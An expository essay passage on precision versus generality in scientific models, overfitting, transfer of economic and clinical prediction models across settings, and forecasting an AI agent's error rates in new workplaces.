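Counting possible targets would not show which range covers more. There are infinitely many values between 1.49 and 1.51, and we can pair them one to one with the values between 1.4 and 1.6, so neither range has "more". The argument avoids this problem because it needs only the fact that one range contains the other. *The generality of scientific models* criticises counting cases to measure generality and proposes using measure theory instead, which extends ideas such as length and area to other sets. If we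 use length, the generality of R = 1.5 ± 0.1 is 0.2 and that of R = 1.50 ± 0.01 is 0.02. Precision is then one divided by generality, so the trade-off is strict for any two ranges, even if neither contains the other. But somebody has to choose the measure. A biologist who thinks values near 2 are much more likely, and gives them more weight, could find that R = 2.00 ± 0.05 is more general than R = 1.5 ± 0.1.

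### How a better theory can gain both

The last row of the table shows that a more precise description can cover more actual populations. R = 2.00 ± 0.05 is twice as precise as R = 1.5 ± 0.1, and it covers six populations instead of four. This is consistent with the subset argument because neither range contains the other. A biologist who began with 1.5 ± 0.1 could gain both precision and generality by switching to 2.00 ± 0.05.

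Someone who knew why the populations differ could do better still. Suppose that the moths with R = 1.42 live at 14°C, those with 1.50 and 1.505 at 15°C, those with 1.58 at 16°C, and the other six populations at 20°C. Then the description

R = 0.1 × (temperature in °C) ± 0.04

covers all ten, with a precision of 12.5. It beats both 1.5 ± 0.1 and 2.00 ± 0.05 on both counts. The trade-off returns as soon as the biologist tries to sharpen the new description: at ±0.02, it loses the populations with 1.97 and 2.04 and covers eight. (The formula also needs a thermometer reading from each site, and with only ten populations the pattern could be luck.)

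Omar did something similar when he separated typed invoices from handwritten ones.

The proof shows that making a theory's numbers more precise, without otherwise changing the theory, makes it less general. It doesn't limit how precise and general a new theory can be, so it doesn't support Park's "pick two".

### Why bolder claims are less probable

A forecaster can always claim to be both precise and general, as Ruth did. The philosopher Karl Popper compared four claims about orbits. "All planets move in ellipses" is the weakest. "All heavenly bodies in closed orbits move in ellipses" is more general. "All planets move in circles" is more precise, because a circle is a special kind of ellipse. "All heavenly bodies in closed orbits move in circles" is both more general and more precise than the first, and it implies the other three.

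The claim that all heavenly bodies in closed orbits move in circles is also false, as the orbit of Mars shows. Popper held that the more content a theory has, the less probable it is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. This is the subset argument applied to ways the world could be. A circle is a kind of ellipse, so every world in which that claim is true is also one in which all planets move in ellipses, but the reverse doesn't hold. The claim about circles therefore can't be more probable than the claim about ellipses.

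Popper treated precision and generality as compatible because both add to a theory's content. Matthewson and Weisberg found a conflict because they counted only the cases a description fits, whereas Popper counted every case a claim is about, including those where the claim is false.

Suppose Ruth estimates that the agent fails at 2% of one kind of office task, and she has a 30% chance of being roughly right. If she makes similar estimates for ten kinds of task that fail for unrelated reasons, her chance of being roughly right about all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If a single cause determined the failure rate in all ten, her chance could be as high as 30%. A good theory makes a broad, precise claim less risky by giving a reason to expect that the cases will turn out alike.

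Popper thought scientists should still prefer the improbable theory, provided it comes close to the truth, because it is easier to test and predicts more if it survives. This is good advice for people who can be wrong many times, but it suits the manager of the shipping company less well, because she has to decide this month how many clerks to keep and would rather have a less precise forecast that is probably true.

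Popper's comparison, like the proof, applies only when one statement follows from the other. Neither "R is between 1.4 and 1.6" nor "R is between 1.95 and 2.05" follows from the other, so finding out which is more probable requires observing moths as well as logic.

### Cane toads and electrons

How many actual targets a more precise description excludes depends on how much the targets differ. Matthewson and Weisberg contrasted cane toads with electrons. As far as anyone can tell, every electron has the same mass, so physicists can state it to about ten significant figures and still cover every electron. One female cane toad may lay 8,000 eggs at a time and another 30,000, so a description of a clutch as 20,000 ± 100 eggs will exclude most toads.

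The mass of the electron also shows why the three kinds of trade-off are worth separating. Adding another digit to the measured mass can't increase the number of electrons covered, so there is still an increase trade-off. But there is no Levins trade-off, because the description can be as precise as physicists can make it and still cover every electron.

Whether two things are alike depends on which aspect of them a scientist wants to model. Electrons differ in speed, and a description that specified their speed to ten figures would cover hardly any of them. Cane toads normally all have 22 chromosomes, so a biologist can state that number exactly and still cover nearly all of them. Precision excludes fewer cases when a scientist models fewer aspects. If tightening any one of three unrelated parameters excludes half the toads, tightening all three leaves only an eighth.

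A looser standard of fit also reduces the loss of generality. Suppose a biologist accepts a model if its R is within 0.08 of the real value. Then R = 1.50 ± 0.01 covers everything from 1.41 to 1.59, including all four slower moth populations, so being ten times more precise than R = 1.5 ± 0.1 no longer excludes any of them. The more precise description now leaves out half of the range that the less precise one covers, instead of nine-tenths.

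But this makes the biologist's predictions less accurate. For the slowest population, an R of 1.50 implies that the moths will multiply by 58 in ten years, when they will actually multiply by 33. In *What are General Models About?*, Elliott-Graves describes how a model tends to fit each system less well as people apply it to more of them. A looser standard lets the biologist count more populations as covered, but it doesn't make the model any better at describing them.

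### When the differences are causes

Elliott-Graves (2018), in *Generality and Causal Interdependence in Ecology*, argued that differences in what things are made of matter less than differences in what affects them. She started from Matthewson's example of the Airbus A380. The plane is extremely complicated, but each one is very like the next, so engineers can model it precisely and realistically and still cover all of them. Complexity alone therefore doesn't prevent a precise model from covering many cases.

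A precise description of one system may not fit another, even if both have the same parts. Ecologists have found the same species of plants and soil microbes in different prairies, where their interactions helped the plants in some, harmed them in others and had no effect in the rest. Different parts can also do the same job, as sardines and anchovies do in marine food chains. Elliott-Graves calls systems causally heterogeneous if different factors drive them, or if the same factors have different effects.

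Some of these factors are in places researchers might not think to look. Fish in ponds eat dragonfly larvae, adult dragonflies eat bees, and bees pollinate St John's wort, a flowering plant. Ecologists who studied only the land could see that some places had fewer dragonflies and more flowers, but they couldn't tell that fish were the reason.

She thinks that causal heterogeneity mainly creates a trade-off between generality and realism, whereas Matthewson held that the trade-off was between generality and precision. To generalise, scientists leave out whatever is peculiar to each system. A model of several aircraft can safely leave out the logos on their sides, but if the aircraft have different engines, a model that leaves out the engines will go badly wrong. She argues that the peculiarities of ecological systems often matter in the way the engines do.

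Elliott-Graves's main case is how forests respond to drought. Some models distinguish up to 15 types of plant but have very few parameters for anything below ground, because roots and soils vary so much. A group of ecologists argued in 2016 that this had made the models' predictions inaccurate. They proposed adding the root and soil factors that matter in each forest and restricting the models to forests in drought. Elliott-Graves defends such modest generalisations, which cover only some systems of one type. Her position is sensible, but she reports no test in which the more realistic models predicted droughts' effects better. She explains why a restricted model could be more accurate, but not how much more accurate it would be.

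The same problem affects predictions about the future. Exotic plants often do badly with the local soil microbes when they first arrive and later begin to benefit from them, even though the species haven't changed. A model that was accurate for a meadow ten years ago may therefore no longer be accurate.

### Models that people can test

Levins used his trade-off to justify studying one problem with many models. Michael Goldsby pointed out in *The “Structure” of the “Strategy”* (2013) that philosophers had examined the trade-off but not how it was supposed to justify this practice. He found two justifications in Levins's work and argued that a trade-off between generality and precision can't support one of them. The moth example suggests why the proof, at least, gives so little reason to build several models. R = 1.5 ± 0.1 and R = 1.50 ± 0.01 are the same equation with a wider or narrower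 range for R, so a biologist can switch between them without building a new model.

Another reason scientists use many models is that they can't measure everything. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, argued that a model tends to be harder to use across many settings if scientists can measure its parameters in the experiments available to them. One reason is scale, since ecologists want to understand what happens to many species over decades and across large areas, but they usually experiment on a few square metres and regard ten years as a long study.

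In 1994, Kenneth Wilson wanted to know how many eggs a certain beetle should lay on one seed, given that the larvae inside the seed compete for food. He ran eight experiments to measure, for example, how crowding affects the larvae's adult weight and how long females take to lay. He could then compare his results with the predictions of several models, but all his data came from one population of one species. By contrast, R. A. Fisher's 1930 theorem about natural selection applies to populations of any organism, but a biologist would need the growth rate of every genetic type to calculate anything with it. Fisher expected that this information would always be lacking, partly because there are often more possible types than there are animals.

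Physicists sometimes get both precision and generality. Some properties of materials, at a scale between single atoms and the whole object, are stable enough to measure and don't depend on most of what the atoms are doing. One model can then work for very different materials, and physicists can check its parameters in the laboratory.

Because such cases exist, Rice describes the relation as attenuation, meaning that more of one property makes the other harder to get but not impossible. This seems right, but he picked his three examples to illustrate three outcomes, so they can't show how often scientists have to choose. His trade-off also differs from the one Matthewson and Weisberg proved. People can specify a parameter to six decimal places without being able to measure it, and they can usefully apply a model to systems it describes falsely, as chemists do when they treat real gases as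 ideal.

People who evaluate AI systems face a choice like Wilson's. They can score an agent's work on 5,000 invoices in an afternoon, but testing it on a year of office work would take a year.

### How alike AI systems are

A developer can run a million copies of a language model from one file of parameters, and the copies are as indistinguishable as electrons, whereas individual toads differ. If an agent's failures depended only on that file, a precise failure rate measured at one firm would hold at every other firm that used the same agent, and the added precision would not reduce the number of cases covered.

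But the copies do different work. In the example, the same agent does worse at the shipping company than at its first firm, much as the same plants grow well in one prairie and poorly in the next. Different models vary more, because developers train them on different text, reward them for different things and connect them to different tools. Developers also replace models often, so a forecast about "AI agents" has to cover some that don't exist yet.

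How much coverage a forecast loses by being more precise also depends on what it predicts. Suppose an agent completes each step of a job correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. It will finish 90% of ten-step jobs and 37% of hundred-step jobs. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right will finish 99% of ten-step jobs and 90% of hundred-step jobs. Tom's forecast that long jobs fail more often is true of both agents, and of any other agent that makes occasional mistakes of this kind, but a forecast that 63% of hundred-step jobs will fail is true of only the first of these two agents.

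Whether real agents are alike enough for precise forecasts to carry over therefore depends on what causes their failures. Some differences between two agents, or two offices, will matter as little as an aircraft's logo, and others as much as its engines.

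## Why the model that fits one setting best may predict worse in another

The proof about ranges of R took each description as given. In practice, scientists have to estimate a model from data, and any data set contains accidents as well as lasting patterns. A flexible model, one that can take many different shapes, will fit both, which statisticians call overfitting. This is a second reason a model that does very well on one data set can do badly on another, and it doesn't depend on how precise the predictions are.

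### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose that the 5,000 invoices at the agent's first firm came from 100 suppliers, 50 from each. Ninety suppliers type their invoices and ten write them by hand, and the agent's true failure rate is 1% on typed invoices and 11% on handwritten ones. Ines, Omar and a new forecaster, Lena, each try to predict what percentage of the next 50 invoices from each supplier will go wrong. Ines uses one rate, 2%, for every supplier. Omar uses one rate for suppliers who type and another for those who don't. Lena uses each supplier's own past rate, so if two of a supplier's 50 invoices went wrong, she predicts 4%.

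Lena's forecasts fit the old invoices perfectly because they repeat the old results. But much of what she recorded is luck. If the true failure rate is 1%, about 54 of the 90 suppliers who type will have had no failures in 50 invoices, and the rest will have had at least one. Lena treats this chance pattern as a difference between suppliers, so her forecasts assume it will recur, and it won't.

Statisticians split the error that a model can expect on new cases into three parts:

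expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the model's predictions would be from the truth on average, if we could estimate it again and again from fresh samples. Variance is how much the predictions would jump about from one sample to the next. Noise is the luck in the new cases themselves, which would remain even if we knew every true rate. For the three forecasters, in squared percentage points averaged over the suppliers, the parts are:

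| Forecaster | Rates estimated | Error on old invoices | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Error on new invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 12.70 | 9.00 | 0.04 | 3.74 | 12.78 |
| Omar | 2 | 3.52 | 0 | 0.22 | 3.74 | 3.96 |
| Lena | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 7.48 |

Lena does best on the old invoices, but Omar does best on the new ones. Lena's rates are unbiased but have high variance because each is based on only 50 invoices. Ines's single rate has almost no variance, but it is wrong for every supplier. Omar's predictions have little bias or variance because he found the difference that matters.

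A false model can also predict better than a true one. If the agent failed on only 5% of handwritten invoices, Ines's single rate would be 1.4%, with a squared bias of 1.44 and a variance of 0.03. Lena's variance would be 2.73, so Ines would predict better, even though she wrongly assumes that all suppliers are alike and Lena allows for their differences. With 500 old invoices from each supplier instead of 50, Lena's variance would fall to about 0.27 and she would again predict better.

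### Simplicity as a guide to accuracy

Forecasters usually see only how well a model fits the old data, so they need some way to discount that fit when the model is flexible. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike published one in 1973. His criterion estimates how well a model will predict from

log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the data at its best-fitting parameter values. An extra parameter therefore improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. For the invoices, Ines's model scores −490 − 1 = −491 and Omar's scores −425 − 2 = −427. Lena's would typically score about −376 − 100 = −476. This ranks Omar first, Lena second and Ines last, the same order as on the new invoices.

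Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories…*, argued that data can support a scientist's choice of what form of curve to draw through a set of points, because Akaike's result provides an estimate of how accurately each form will predict. Philosophers had mostly thought that data alone couldn't settle this choice, and that it had to come from prior probabilities, background theory or a preference for simplicity. Forster and Sober thought the result also helped explain why scientists value theories that are unified and not ad hoc. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, calls their point "quite a revelation" for philosophers, who had tended to treat simplicity as an obscure metaphysical idea that takes great insight to apply. On this account, simple models predict better because each unnecessary parameter is another way to fit chance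 variation in the data, not because simple models are more likely to be true.

However, Akaike's criterion and the split into bias, variance and noise both assume that the new data will be the same kind as the old. So does the usual check on overfitting, in which researchers estimate a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. Liang (2025) points out in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that such a test estimates how a model will do on new data from the same distribution. If the shipping company uses none of the first firm's 100 suppliers, Lena has no rates for its suppliers. Akaike's criterion also can't show whether the failures come from handwriting or from odd payment terms if the same ten suppliers have both, because a model based on either will get the same score.

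### Measuring error in a new domain

Economists often have to predict in places where they have no data, for instance how many households in one Indian village will take up small loans, given figures from another village. Many of them believe that economic theories carry over to new places better than machine learning does. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, worked out a way to test this, using three measures:

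- Transfer error is the error that a model makes in a new domain after researchers have estimated it in another.
- Normalised transfer error is the transfer error divided by the lowest error that any of the methods under comparison achieves when researchers fit it directly to the new domain.
- Transfer deterioration is the transfer error divided by the same method's own error when researchers fit it directly to the new domain.

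Suppose a model estimated on French data predicts German answers with an error of $6, which is its transfer error. The same model fitted to German data has an error of $4, and the best available method has an error of $3. Dividing $6 by $3 gives a normalised transfer error of 2, which accounts for some groups of people being harder to predict than others, whatever the method. Dividing $6 by $4 gives a transfer deterioration of 1.5, which shows how much a forecaster would gain by collecting data in the new place. A bad model can have low deterioration if it is equally bad everywhere.

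To forecast the error in a domain that nobody has seen, the researchers use pairs of domains that they have. With 44 known domains, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to estimate a model in one and test it in another. They compute all 1,892 errors and note the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which holds the middle 90%. Adding an unseen domain would make 45 × 44 = 1,980 pairs. If nothing marks the new domain out from the others in advance, the range has at least this chance of containing the error there:

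0.9 × 1,892 / 1,980 = 86%

(The 2023 paper guaranteed only 81% for the same range. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in a later version of *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, proved the higher figure.)

This guarantee rises with the number of domains, not the number of cases in each. With five firms, it would be 60%. Someone with data from a single firm has no pairs.

The guarantee also requires that the known domains and the new one come independently from the same source. The domains may differ a great deal, but not in a predictable way, such as a trend over time. The assumption fails if experimenters choose their sites selectively, as in a set of energy-saving experiments, mentioned by Andrews and colleagues, where the choice of sites was related to the size of the effect. Researchers can weaken the assumption if they can limit how different the new domain's source is.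 For example, if a given sample might be up to five times more or less likely there, the range gets wider and the guarantee falls to 56%. The assumption also fails for forecasts about AI systems, because developers keep improving the systems, so next year's agent isn't a random draw from the same source as this year's.

### Theories against algorithms

The researchers applied their method to lotteries with two possible prizes, using data on certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the sure payment that a person considers as good as playing the lottery. For example, someone might consider a sure $3 as good as an even chance of $10 or nothing. The data came from 14 papers and covered 44 groups of subjects, each of which the researchers treated as a separate domain. One paper, by l'Haridon and Vieider, supplied 30 of the groups, each from a different country. The smallest group gave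 72 answers and the largest 8,906.

They tested two economic models. In expected utility theory, people weigh the value of each prize by its probability, and extra dollars usually matter less the more one already has. For prizes x and z, where x has probability p, the predicted certainty equivalent y satisfies

yᵃ = p × xᵃ + (1 − p) × zᵃ

Researchers estimate a from the data. Cumulative prospect theory lets the value of money follow different curves for gains and losses. It also replaces p with a weight,

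w(p) = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)

so that people can misjudge probabilities. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.6, a 1% chance counts as about 6%. This theory has four parameters in all.

The researchers compared these with two standard machine-learning algorithms. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize is above $20, and predicts the average answer in each group. Kernel regression predicts mainly from people's answers to similar lotteries. Neither algorithm contains any assumption about how people value money or risk.

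Within a group, the algorithms predicted slightly better than the theories. Ten times, the researchers estimated each method on nine-tenths of a group's data and tested it on the remaining tenth. Both algorithms beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility theory's was 21% larger.

The theories did better across groups. The random forest was sometimes much worse than cumulative prospect theory but rarely much better. The 81% forecast interval for normalised transfer error ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. At the lower end, both models' errors were about 2% above the best available. At the upper end, the forest's error was more than six times the best and prospect theory's was more than two and a half times, so neither was very reliable.

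The researchers also tuned the algorithms' settings, such as the size of the trees, to predict as well as possible within the group that supplied the training data. The tuned algorithms made worse predictions for other groups than the same algorithms with default settings.

The theories transferred better between groups but were a little less accurate within each one. This isn't the trade-off that Matthewson and Weisberg proved, because the theories didn't transfer better by being vaguer. All four methods give an exact dollar figure for every lottery.

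The size of the gap is uncertain. Thirty of the 44 domains came from one paper, although the algorithms still transferred worse when the researchers treated each paper as a single domain. The gap also narrowed when they trained each method on three groups instead of one, so algorithms trained on data from many domains might do considerably better.

### When structure helps

Overfitting does not seem to be the main reason the algorithms predicted worse in new settings. Random forests are very flexible, so they might have picked up oddities of one group that don't hold in the next. But that should also have hurt them across the 30 groups from l'Haridon and Vieider's study, 29 of which had priced the same 28 lotteries, while the other had priced 24 of those. When the researchers used only these groups, the gap nearly vanished, and the intervals for raw transfer error were indistinguishable.

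In their 2025 version, Andrews and colleagues added the opposite test. They combined the answers from all 30 countries and treated each of the 24 shared lotteries as its own domain, so a method had to learn from one lottery and predict another. The theories' lead was even larger than in the main comparison.

A small example from the paper shows why. Suppose that people in one domain value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility theory fits this exactly if a is about 0.58, and a decision tree fits it by predicting $3 for every lottery. In another domain, people value the same lottery at $4, and both methods miss by $1. In a third, the lottery pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The theory predicts about $10.87. The tree still predicts $3, for a lottery that never pays less than $10. (The paper gives the theory's prediction as $10.80,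 from a parameter value that doesn't fit the $3 answer.)

So the theories helped with covariate shift, where the inputs changed, but gave no clear advantage with concept shift, where people in different countries answered the same questions differently. Omar's knowledge of handwriting wouldn't help him with a concept shift either. He would need new data or some account of what changed, as researchers do when they adjust a causal result for a new population.

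The gap also depended heavily on a few groups. In three of the 44, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied, so an algorithm trained on one of them could not learn how answers depend on the prizes. The random forest's transfer error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's when it learned from one of these groups, and about 1.4 times when it learned from any other. The three groups account for 129 of the 1,892 pairs, or 7%. The upper end of the forecast interval depends on the worst 5%, so these pairs may explain much of the difference between 2.62 and 6.42. Without them, the random forest still transferred clearly worse than prospect theory, though it had been slightly ahead within groups, but the reversal was much smaller.

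Prospect theory's advantage seems to be that the same four parameters apply to every lottery. Once researchers have estimated them from a few lotteries, they can use the theory to predict choices in all the rest, and those predictions are good if people treat different lotteries consistently. Rigidity alone doesn't explain the theory's success. Liang describes a measure of how much a model rules out, from 0 for a model that can fit any pattern to 1 for one that fits random patterns no better than a crude baseline. Prospect theory scores only 0.28 for lotteries with two prizes, despite having only four parameters. Forster and Sober described a different advantage, which comes from not fitting chance variation in the data. A simple model with the wrong structure, like the tree that always predicts $3, can't extrapolate even though it avoids unnecessary parameters.

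### How widely the finding applies

Liang, who co-wrote the lottery study, concludes from a review of the field that more evidence is needed to say how broadly economic models carry over better than black-box algorithms. Besides the lottery study, the review includes only one other direct comparison, also in economics. It concerns programmes that pay poor families on conditions such as sending their children to school. In 2019, Gechter and colleagues found that structural economic models gave better policy recommendations for such programmes in new contexts than black-box algorithms did.

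Most of the comparisons that Liang reports are within a single domain, and their results are mixed. One way to score them is by a model's completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

If a crude guess has an error of 10, the best possible prediction has an error of 6 and the model has an error of 7, the model is 75% complete. Economic models are nearly complete when predicting certainty equivalents of lotteries with two or three outcomes, and average rates of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. They fall far short of machine learning when predicting choices about lotteries with unknown probabilities and people's first moves in unfamiliar games. Nobody has yet found what distinguishes the problems on which these models do well.

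A theory can also succeed because of the cases researchers happened to choose. In 2019, Fudenberg and Liang studied a simple theory of how people play games, which says that each player chooses the best reply to an opponent who moves at random. It predicted existing experiments very well. They then trained an algorithm to find games where the theory was likely to fail and had people play them, and the theory predicted their play badly. Fudenberg and Liang had also looked at games in the existing data that a prediction algorithm got right and the theory got wrong, and noticed that players were avoiding risk. Once they added this to the theory, it predicted the existing data as well as the algorithm did and continued to do well on other games.

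Liang sees a tension between making a model complete and making it restrictive, but thinks it can be avoided in some cases. If scientists knew the true rule for a problem, a model consisting of that rule alone would exclude as much as possible and predict as well as possible. They need looser models when they are unsure of the rule, or when they want one model to cover settings where the rule differs. This resembles Levins's position in that the conflict comes partly from what scientists don't know and partly from how much their subjects vary.

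Accurate prediction doesn't show that a model has found the rule, either. The review describes two experiments by Vafa and colleagues with neural networks. One network, trained on records of New York taxi rides, could usually find the shortest route between two points, but the street map implied by its answers looked little like the city and included physically impossible streets. Another, trained on the orbits of planets, learned to predict them almost perfectly. After further training on a small dataset for a task that required Newton's laws of motion and gravity, it extrapolated poorly.

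## When a validated model fails elsewhere, and what lets a result carry over

Doctors often use predictive models far from where researchers built them. For example, a team in one country develops a formula for a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery, and hospitals in other countries adopt it. Before they do, someone is supposed to validate the model by comparing its predictions with what happened to real patients. Internal validation uses patients from the same population as the original data, such as patients whose data the researchers held back. External validation uses new patients, usually from another hospital or a later year.

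Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argued in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that even a successful external validation isn't enough to call a model valid. Patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over time, so a good result at one hospital shows only how the model performed there at the time.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

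Discrimination is how well a model separates patients at higher risk from those at lower risk. The usual measure is the c-statistic, also called the area under the curve or AUC. It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the disease than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often the event occurs. If a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of cancer, about 100 of them should turn out to have it. Doubling every risk from a well-calibrated model doesn't change how it ranks patients, so the c-statistic stays the same. But a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the predicted risk is at least 10% would then order one for patients whose real risk is 5%.

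Van Calster and colleagues report that calibration usually suffers more than discrimination when a model is used in a new place or at a later time. One of their examples is EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% and the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, so the model predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. Yet its c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline. The researchers suggested that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to operate.

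This fits Levins's preference for comparisons over numbers. EuroSCORE's comparisons ("this patient is at greater risk than that one") were less precise than its numerical predictions ("this patient's risk is 7.6%"), but they stayed accurate much longer.

### Why performance varies between hospitals

The performance of a model that predicted which Covid patients would die in hospital varied widely when researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Overall, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths that the model predicted. But the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the researchers expected the result for a new group to fall, ran from 23 deaths per 100 predicted to 189. Someone about to use the model on a new group couldn't have known whether it would predict about four times as many deaths as occurred or only about half as many. The prediction interval for the c-statistic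 ran from 0.63, which is poor, to 0.87, which is good.

Some of this variation comes from the patients rather than from any fault in the model. Similar patients are harder to rank. When researchers tested 104 models of heart disease on new data, the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64. The new data came from clinical trials, which tend to recruit similar patients. After the researchers adjusted for this, the median was 0.68, so about a third of the fall was due to the mix of patients in the trials.

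The share of patients who have a disease also varies between hospitals. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. A risk estimate of 26% for every patient would be right on average at the specialist centres but 2.6 times too high at the others.

Differences in measurement are harder to notice. In another study of ovarian tumours, 40 clinicians recorded whether their patients were using hormonal therapy. The share recorded as using it ranged from about 0% to about 20% depending on the clinician, partly because the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model that uses this answer could give the same woman different risks depending on who recorded it. Better measurements can also make a model's predictions worse, for example if it was fitted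 to sloppy blood-pressure readings and is then given careful ones.

Van Calster and colleagues also describe a neural network that looked for hip fractures in X-rays. It had a c-statistic of 0.78 on a randomly held-out set of patients. When the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight and a few other respects, this fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than chance. The network had apparently relied much more on who the patients were and how the hospital had handled them than on their bones. The random split couldn't reveal this because the training and test data came from the same scanners.

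The paper's title is more sceptical than its advice. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good, consistent results from tens of varied hospitals would be reassuring, though still no guarantee for the next one. But no number of tests can guarantee a result in an untested place, so if validation required that guarantee, hardly any claim about the world would be validated. The paper's more useful advice is to measure how much performance varies between places, test a model locally before using it, and then keep checking and updating it.

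### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, released a model that gave each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, but only about 12% of those involved sepsis.

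The drop to 0.63 combines a change of hospital with a change in what counted as a correct prediction, and the published figures don't separate the two. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had stepped in. A score that rose because a doctor was already suspicious could therefore count as a success in Epic's test but not in Singh's. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the useful one. Epic objected that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and hadn't calibrated the model for their own patients, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts'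 *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

Another team later compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, as Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers thought sepsis might be harder to pick out among very sick patients.

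Epic released a new version in August 2022 and changed its definition of sepsis to the current international one, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Hospitals can also adjust this version to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems that had all made this adjustment. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran in the background at the same sites. The old version performed well at some sites, so the 2021 result, like Epic's own figures, described its performance at a particular place and time.

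With the new model, the same alert threshold still gives different results at different sites. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% with Emory's threshold. Even with the right threshold for each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

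Measured performance can also depend on whether researchers evaluate each hospital stay or each prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local adjustment at three hospitals around Boston. When they judged each stay by its highest score, the AUC was 0.86, and 14.5% of the patients flagged had sepsis. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were right, which is the more relevant figure for a nurse who has to respond to every alert.

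### Reweighting a result for a new place

Testing again in each new place is sound advice, but it isn't always possible before a decision is due. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, asked when somebody could work out a result for a new population without repeating the experiment there. They complained that researchers readily list the "threats" to carrying a result over but rarely state the assumptions that would justify it. (They thought this was partly because listing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.)

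Their main example is a trial in Los Angeles that measures how well a treatment works in each age group. People in New York are older on average. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, the result for New York is

P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) P\*(z)

x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The star marks quantities for New York, and Σ means a sum over the age groups. "do(x)" means that somebody assigned the treatment, as in a trial, rather than just observing who took it. The formula weights the Los Angeles result for each age group by the share of New Yorkers in that group.

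The same sum works for an AI agent. Say that tests at one office show that it succeeds at 90% of simple tasks and 40% of complex ones. If 80% of the office's tasks are simple, its overall success rate is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

At a second office, only 30% of tasks are simple. If the agent does as well on each type there as it did before, its success rate will be

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%

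Omar did this when he worked out that the agent would get 6% of the shipping company's invoices wrong.

The "do" matters because the 40% must be the agent's success rate on complex tasks assigned without selection. If clerks at the first office had given the agent only the complex tasks they thought it could manage, it might have succeeded at 60% of them. The forecast for the second office would then be 69%, which would be too high if the clerks there give the agent every task.

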